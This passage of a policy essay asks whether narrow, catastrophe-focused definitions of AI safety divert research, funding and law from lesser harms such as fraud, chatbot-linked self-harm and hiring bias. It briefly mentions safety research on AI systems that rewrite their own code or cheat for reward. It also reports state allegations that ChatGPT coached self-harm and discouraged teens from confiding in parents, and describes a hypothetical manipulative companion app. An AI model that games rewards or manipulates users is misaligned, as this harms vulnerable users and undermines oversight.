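The OECD's system covers all five events, a clear advantage over SB 53. But it classes both the £500 fraud and the attack on Hugging Face as incidents, and the British test as a hazard, which sounds less important. A government that published only a yearly total of incidents would mostly be counting events like the fraud, as BP counted sprained ankles. To find the warnings, its analysts would also have to read the hazards and group all the events by cause.

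## Effects on research, funding and public concern

A narrow definition could do damage even where no law or reporting rule uses it, by drawing attention and money away from the harms it leaves out. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this complaint in its headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

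If a focus on catastrophe distracts people from lesser harms, then without it the public would worry more about those harms, researchers would publish more about them, or funders would spend more on them. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without that focus. Suppose grants for research on biased algorithms rise from $100 million to $120 million while spending on catastrophic risks triples. If the grants would have reached $150 million had nobody been interested in catastrophes, the distraction has cost bias researchers $30 million, but funding records would show only the $20 million increase.

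### The argument step by step

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the complaint from newspapers and blogs. The first premise in their version is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from the harms of today's AI.

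Some writers doubt nearly all of the effects attributed to these definitions. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both this rise and public fear of AI. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries and usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, which suggests that companies still worry about embarrassing failures in their current products. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophes.

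That last example is weaker now, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Signing it did not undo the deepfake laws, however, which fits the broader point by Swoboda and colleagues that attention is not always fixed. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", citing steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

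Steady growth is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, because the bias researchers in the invented example also had growing budgets. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about current harms may want developers to remove bias and abuse from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does little good.

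They also test the effects of talk, which takes few resources. A newspaper can run articles on extinction and biased hiring in the same week, but an institute with ten testers has to choose what they work on. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for a definition that determines how a budget is spent than for a public debate.

### What people worry about after reading of extinction

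The best evidence about public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

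One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about current harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would be similar in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. Participants in the first experiment rated only capability, and those in the second rated only likelihood and impact.

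The headlines about existential risk raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If people can worry about only a limited number of things, their ratings of current harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings.

| Rating of current harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
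|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change this large. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four hypotheses would, on average, pass the usual 5% test by luck.

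The only fall in the table, 0.42 points, narrowly fails that test after the adjustment, but it is the result the distraction argument predicts. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true change among such participants probably lies between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A small fall is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. The results may differ because the British half of the second sample reacted differently, or because each person rated one statement of each kind in the second experiment and all of them in the third. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and slightly more cautious than their title.

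Participants in the third experiment thought current harms much more likely than existential ones but gave the two about the same score for impact. It is strange that human extinction scored no higher than biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad, in which case these scores are a poor measure of how large they think a harm would be.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also showed participants, recruited through the survey website Prolific, five headlines on a single occasion, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of press coverage. Participants could rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, but a voter who can ask a candidate only one question has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked for some rankings and invited people to sign a petition, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

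Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy, tested messages on 1,063 people to learn which ones move people. They argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. Their results suggest that campaigners who talk only about extinction may be wasting their effort, which is a different problem from distraction.

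Longer exposure can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. An audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical. Still, a similar survey that also asked about fraud and discrimination would be a harder test than five headlines of whether existential risk distracts people from other harms.

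Specialists' worries are spread across several kinds of risk rather than concentrated on catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of experts chose, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

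### What safety researchers publish

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) contains the fullest count of safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic work, Web of Science and Scopus, up to November 1, 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete".

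This produced 2,666 papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383, which they sorted by the main risk each addressed.

The largest group of papers covers noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples or a smudged image that lead a program to the wrong answer. The next largest groups cover poor monitoring of AI systems, including the difficulty of seeing how they work, and systems built to the wrong specification. Smaller groups cover failures to enforce control, unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, deliberate attacks, and changing conditions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covers machines that rewrite their own code or cheat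 to obtain a reward, and includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

These results depend heavily on the three search words. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, especially in research on mislabelled data, so noise and outliers would be expected to come out on top. A paper on ethnic discrimination in lending is more likely to use "fair" or "bias", and the search would miss it unless it also contained one of the three words. Privacy does appear in the review, but the review can't be used to estimate how much research there is on privacy or discrimination.

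The search also undercounts work on catastrophe. Much of that work appears on online forums and as preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums and most preprints. Their categories can also hide a paper's purpose. They classify research on machines whose goals differ from people's under failure to enforce control, although many of the people who do it are worried about extinction.

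The review supports only the conclusion that, by late 2023, existential risk had not come to dominate peer-reviewed research described as work on safe, robust or aligned AI. It can't show whether bias research shrank, because the reviewers did not search for it.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a narrow focus on extinction "sidelines" engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems. Her own data show little sign of this in journals, where yearly publications have climbed since 2016 and about two thirds of the papers propose or test a practical remedy. Engineers may still be overlooked in congressional hearings and newspapers, where she says talk of extinction has grown, but the review did not count hearings or news articles.

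*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. It warns that some of the apparent rise may come from different definitions, since the later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions.

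#### A community with its own institutions

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, study the people whom Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search mostly missed. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety became the shared ideas of one community, which spread them through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, adds in a summary of the research that members of this community now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who have never read the forums.

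This history could support either side of the argument. The forums, prizes and training courses that the community built for itself did not take places away from scholars of discrimination. But career advice may draw a talented graduate to existential risk when she would otherwise have studied biased policing. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they can't say how often this happened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

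### Where the money goes

Private funding for catastrophic AI risk has grown quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

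Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin puts Coefficient's giving in 2025 at $409 million because it combines two of the organisation's funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. The two figures for Coefficient's giving that year differ by $58 million, depending on what counts as AI safety.

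Funders also differ on which harms they include. Coefficient's programme for founders of new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which may give about $250 million in 2026, puts AI's effects on young people under "AI resilience", alongside defences against biological attacks and hacking. By November it had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much money goes to work on young people and how much to work on pandemics.

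The best-known funding for work on other harms is a pledge by a coalition of ten foundations to spend $500 million over five years, announced in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The coalition defines its scope by area of life, covering the arts, work, democracy, education and security. Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, reports that the coalition announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026. MacArthur also announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the effort.

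Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, and the safety funders' $1.85 billion is more than 18 times as large. This ratio is a poor estimate of how funding for safety compares with funding for work on lesser harms. Humanity AI is only one coalition, and some of its money will support artists and schools rather than prevent harm. Consumer-protection agencies, courts, universities, banks' fraud departments and technology companies' moderation teams do much of the work on lesser harms, and no reliable total for it exists. The safety figure also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend themselves.

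Even a correct ratio would not show that one cause had taken money from the other. Coefficient works on about a dozen causes and has made very large gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it stopped funding work on AI catastrophes, the money might well go to mosquito nets rather than to testing loan models for bias. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. They seem to have cared about catastrophe first and given more as they grew more alarmed.

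The total available for charity may also be growing. The Next Web reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That would make it possible to fund both causes, though the new donors will have their own interests.

The competition is more plausible within a single company or agency. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson pointed to may be an example, but even these are only suggestive, because many technology companies were then laying off staff of all kinds.

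### What American policy documents mention

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They sorted the documents by 24 types of risk, without separating large harms from lesser ones, and a document could mention several types. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the sorting and to rate whether each document covered a risk in detail, which generally meant at least a paragraph of clear measures. The table shows some of the results.

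| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |

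"Dangerous capabilities" are those that could help cause mass harm, for example by designing weapons. More documents mention them than mention discrimination, but nearly as many discuss discrimination in detail as discuss dangerous capabilities in detail. Privacy comes up far more often than machines with goals of their own, the danger central to most stories about extinction. These counts suggest that fear of catastrophe has not taken over federal policy.

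The count is distorted because it gives the same weight to a bill that died in committee as to a major executive order, and because it omits general laws on lending or employment, which aren't specifically about AI. Those laws already forbid much discrimination, so legislators may see less need for new AI bills about it.

Slow, widely spread damage to jobs, the environment and the balance of power gets little coverage, and hardly any of it is detailed. Only two newer subjects come up less often. Nine documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and none mentions the welfare of AI systems. The *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents, including many of the same American ones, shows a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that risks get more coverage when they fit established regulatory ideas. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*,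 Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws and other instruments by hand and also found economic and social risks almost entirely unaddressed, though this finding rests on one person's scoring. Legislators may be neglecting these harms because no agency is clearly responsible for them, a problem that would exist even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

### Separating a definition from its users' priorities

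No published study appears to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of its users' existing concerns. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest, but they varied what people read about AI, not how an organisation defined its work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the distraction question as contested. It treats these experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

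In the funding figures, the effect of a definition is hard to separate from the effect of the funder's priorities. When Coefficient filters out a proposal about biased lending, it does so by applying its definition, but it wrote that definition to suit a goal it already had. A broader definition might not change the outcome, because the same staff could mark the proposal down later for doing too little about catastrophe. The same difficulty arises with Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's remit, because ministers changed the institute's priorities and name together.

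A funder could test at modest cost whether the definition of AI safety influences funding decisions separately from reviewers' own priorities. It could ask 40 grant reviewers which harms matter most, then give them all the same 100 proposals and the same imaginary budget. Half of them, chosen at random, would use a broad definition of AI safety, and the other half would use one that covers only catastrophes. If even the reviewers who cared most about discrimination funded fewer projects on it under the narrow definition, the definition itself would be influencing their decisions.

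## How excluded harms are governed

Leaving a harm out of a definition of AI safety matters little if somebody else already deals with it. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a $2,000 fraud, for example, but a bank's fraud department will still deal with it. How much the exclusion matters depends on whether other laws cover the harm, no law covers it, or the narrow law overrides the laws that would have covered it.

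Suppose AI-assisted fraud would cost the public $2 billion a year if nothing restrained it, and ordinary fraud law prevents three quarters of that, leaving $500 million in losses. A new AI safety law that covers only catastrophes and leaves fraud law alone doesn't change this figure. If the new law also cancelled fraud law, it would raise losses to $2 billion. If there had never been a fraud law, losses would be $2 billion with or without the new law, and legislators would only have missed a chance to reduce them.

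### Suing over psychological harm

California's SB 53 doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages many separate users to harm themselves. State attorneys general have instead sued over such harm under much older laws.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and selling a defective product. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information.

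The complaint quotes OpenAI's own description of safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This definition is broader than the focus of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which concentrates on harms that could kill thousands. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers will take this to mean more than that it is unlikely to help kill thousands of people. A company can therefore use a narrow definition of safety to plan its tests, but it can't rely on that definition when it advertises.

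To show a defect under its product-liability claim, Florida can argue that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida lists human extinction among the dangers because OpenAI itself has warned of it. This is a weak argument about a chatbot already on sale, and it won't help prove that ChatGPT injured a particular teenager. The complaint then lists "more immediate" dangers, such as advice about suicide and violence.

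Under its consumer law, Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found 20,000 such violations, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Separate small harms can therefore add up under this law, while SB 53's single-incident rule excludes them.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), which brings the total to at least ten states.

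OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. According to Levy, the company requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and it designed the teenage version to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual material.

The states still have to prove their allegations, and OpenAI disputes the legal basis of some similar private claims. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes its defence in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from it, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agree that it is not a product, product-liability law won't cover chatbots, and states will have to rely more on claims about negligence and deception.

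Lawsuits mostly compensate people for past harm, but they can also force companies to change. In August, Meta settled child-safety claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to add protections on Facebook and Instagram. Florida wants more drastic changes from OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Such an order could protect future users, although ChatGPT had been on sale for almost four years when Florida requested the order.

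### Duties before anyone is hurt

Since January 1, 2026, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to take precautions before anyone is injured. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish and follow a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

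SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it doesn't require operators to test whether their chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. If an adult gradually gives up friends for a chatbot and never mentions suicide, the operator may not have violated SB 243.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban has several conditions:

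- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. According to the Act's preamble, significant harm can include damage to psychological health, and harm to one person can be enough. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

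Suppose a companion app falsely tells a lonely user that her friends dislike her, so that she spends more time and money on the app. If she cuts off her friends and becomes depressed, the case fits the ban well. The ban is harder to apply to a chatbot that simply agrees with everything she says, because a regulator would have to show that the flattery was manipulative and impaired her decisions. The ban also covers techniques that distort decisions without the company intending it. But nobody has to approve the app before its release, so a regulator may learn about the harm only from people who have already been hurt.

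OpenAI also tests for some psychological harms outside its *Preparedness Framework*. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which already covered self-harm. In deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 model gave the response the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

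OpenAI estimated at the time that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The test's 9% failure rate can't be applied to this figure because the test used unusually hard cases, but with so many people, even a low failure rate is important. OpenAI has not tied these tests to published levels like High and Critical.

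| Rule or practice | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| State consumer and product law | No routine testing duty; fear of a lawsuit | Damages, penalties and court orders |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocol, disclosure, breaks for known minors | Injured users can sue |
| EU ban on manipulation | Companies may not sell or use a banned system | Fines |
| OpenAI's own tests | The company tests and adjusts models | The company can change a released model |

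The law therefore covers psychological harm from chatbots, but unevenly. Protection is strongest for suicide and for children, and weakest for adults who are harmed gradually over months.

### Discrimination in automated decisions

Laws against discrimination are much older. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does the same for lending and requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

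Title VII also covers some unintended discrimination. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that compares how often different groups succeed:

selection ratio = success rate of the less successful group ÷ success rate of the most successful group

Suppose a program gives interviews to 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The women's rate divided by the men's rate is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem but doesn't settle the case. The employer can defend the program by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally useful method that discriminates less.

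The law is fairly clear, but rejected applicants rarely see the overall results. A woman who doesn't get an interview sees her own rejection, not the other 1,999 results. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, sued the company for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age-discrimination part of the case. Workday denies the claims. Lawsuits like this can reveal how a program works, but only after applicants have been rejected.

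Enforcement has also changed, even though Title VII has not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws, but an individual has far less money and access to data than a federal agency.

Colorado tried to add duties that would apply before anyone lost a job or a loan. Its 2024 AI act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required users to assess those systems' effects. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it in May, before it took effect.

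*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business. The bill drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when such a system materially influences an important decision, explain a bad result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

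These rights would help the woman who didn't get an interview, particularly if the program had misread her work history. They would help less if the program read every record correctly but still disadvantaged women, because each applicant would have to recognise the pattern from her own case. The original act would have required the employer to look for the pattern.

The EU has kept its preventive duties but delayed them. The AI Act classifies many systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

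Existing equality and data-protection laws apply in the meantime. A rejected applicant in Paris or Berlin can still bring a discrimination claim, but employers have 16 more months to use hiring systems that nobody has had to check under the new rules. The postponement is reasonable if companies can't know what the standards will require, but it also means a regulator may have to rely on complaints to find bias that a test could have caught.

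### What Congress might remove

Much of the American cover for lesser harms comes from the states, so a federal law that overrides state law could take it away. The size of the resulting gap depends on two lists of harms:

gap = harms covered by the state rules that Congress removes − harms covered by the federal rules that replace them

If Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules that covered the same risks and were at least as strong, no protection would be lost. If it removed all state AI laws and replaced them only with rules on catastrophes, people could lose state protections against discrimination and psychological harm.

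The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how much state law they would remove. In March the White House published a framework for Congress. According to Biometric Update, the framework would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but would stop them from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired federal rules on catastrophic risk with an override of state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The override would last three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and would not apply to general laws or to what developers do after release.

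This division may not be clean in practice, because Bullock argues that courts would probably look at a law's effect instead of its label. He compares it with a case in which California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law did not let the state give. Likewise, a state might require chatbot operators to prevent certain conversations with children. If they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

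Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have removed Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law that forbids developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

Capitol Releases reports that Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the override. The result was the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the Act targets.

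| State rules | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Removed for three years | Removed, with no end date |
| Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions | Almost certainly removed | Probably kept |
| Child-safety laws for chatbots | Uncertain | Kept |
| General consumer and civil rights laws | Kept | Kept |

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) stops states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. It defines catastrophic risk nearly the same way California does, including the 50-casualty threshold. This high threshold benefits people worried about lesser harms because it also limits which state rules the Act overrides. For example, the Act arguably would not override a state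 rule about disclosing risks that could kill ten people.

The wording on incident reports is looser. It includes reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and gives a "material failure of a safety mitigation" as one example. Suppose a state required developers to report every suicide linked to their chatbots. The act explicitly lets states protect minors, so the rule would still cover them, but a developer could argue that Congress had removed it for adults. A court might reject that argument because the sponsors were plainly thinking of catastrophes. Adding "catastrophic" before "safety" would avoid the dispute.

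Another bill that senators have been working on would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would override only state laws on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's leaked draft would keep state laws on child safety and civil rights.

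### The case for one national rule

A company can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state. If California requires a change in training, people in Ohio will probably get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one standard would give developers clear rules and prevent a "patchwork" of state ones. This argument is strongest for training and for dangers such as engineered viruses, which don't stop at state borders. It is much weaker when a landlord in Denver uses a program to choose tenants, since states have long regulated landlords.

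Bullock's better argument is that the federal government is more capable. Illinois's law requires audits but sets few standards for auditors' competence, and AI companies choose and pay the auditors. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write detailed rules about conflicts of interest. Bullock also says Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing only a cursory safety framework; California has no realistic way to demand more.

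These are good reasons for Congress to act on catastrophic risk, but they don't require it to remove state rules on other subjects. Overriding Colorado's law on hiring software, for example, would not help an auditor check whether a model gives help with nerve gas. Bullock himself supports a one-to-one exchange, in which federal rules replace only state rules that serve the same purpose. He thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written.

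### The case that a narrow federal law would leave a gap

Bullock thinks the June draft's biggest drawback would have been the state laws it prevented from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more capable. California passed its companion-chatbot law within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Under the draft, if a new kind of harm appeared in 2027 and fixing it required changing how developers train models, states would have had to wait for Congress.

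That wait could be long. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, notes that California passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when people generally agree on the change. ARI uses this to argue against making SB 53 the national standard. It objects that SB 53 is too weak on catastrophic risk, not that it leaves out lesser harms, but slow revision would delay fixing either one.

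An override can also leave a company responsible for a problem it can't fix. Suppose a small lender rents a model that rejects too many Black applicants. If states may regulate the lender but not the model's development, the lender has to answer for a fault it can't repair. This might still work, because the lender can switch to another model, and losing customers would give the developer a reason to fix the fault. It would fail if most lenders depended on the same few models with the same bias.

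All the detailed proposals would keep general laws, so the states could continue most of their suits against OpenAI. Florida bases its claims entirely on state law, and *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge has returned the case to a Florida court. But keeping general laws mainly preserves the power to punish harm after it occurs. Many of the duties that apply before harm occurs are in newer AI-specific laws, which are much more vulnerable to being overridden.

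### A test for any narrow definition

Supporters of a narrow definition often say that other laws deal with the harms it leaves out. Anyone can check this by asking for four things:

1. **The harm.** It should be specific, such as "hiring software that rejects women more often", because a word like "bias" can hide several harms with different remedies.
2. **The body responsible.** This should be a named agency, court or official, not "existing law" or "society".
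3. **Its powers.** The body may be able to demand tests before release, or only to sue afterwards. It also needs access to the system or its records.
4. **Its resources.** It needs staff, money and permission to use its powers.

The table applies the test to four harms that narrow definitions leave out.

| Harm | Body responsible | Powers | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages a Florida teenager's self-harm | State attorney general | Can sue for penalties and court orders | State lawyers, now in a major case |
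| Adult in California slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot | None clearly responsible | General consumer law at most | None set aside |
| US hiring software disadvantages women unintentionally | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Can investigate and sue | Orders to give such cases low priority |
| A new frontier model discriminates in Britain | Equality regulator and courts; separate government fairness programmes | Can act on unlawful discrimination; the programmes don't test frontier models | Much less access to models than the AI Security Institute |

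The discrimination in the last two rows is illegal, but resources for enforcing the law are limited, a problem that supporters of narrow definitions seldom mention. In the 2024 fiscal year, before President Trump's order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received about 88,500 complaints of all kinds and filed 111 lawsuits, or about one for every 800 complaints. This ratio understates its work because it settles many other cases without suing, but employers can still see that a lawsuit is unlikely.

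A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of prevention with the expected penalty:

prevent the harm if cost of prevention < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a company would have to spend $5 million to remove a bias from its hiring program, and the penalty for leaving it in would be $50 million. If the chance of a penalty is 20%, the expected penalty is $10 million, so the company fixes the program. If cuts to the enforcement budget reduce the chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $2.5 million, and doing nothing is cheaper even though the law hasn't changed.

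When one of the four answers is missing, legislators can give the harm to another body, or give the existing one more powers or money, without widening the definition of AI safety. For California's dependent adult, they might require companion-chatbot operators to measure emotional reliance and report it to a state health agency. But if a bill would also remove state rules on the harm, its sponsors should be able to give all four answers before Congress votes on it.
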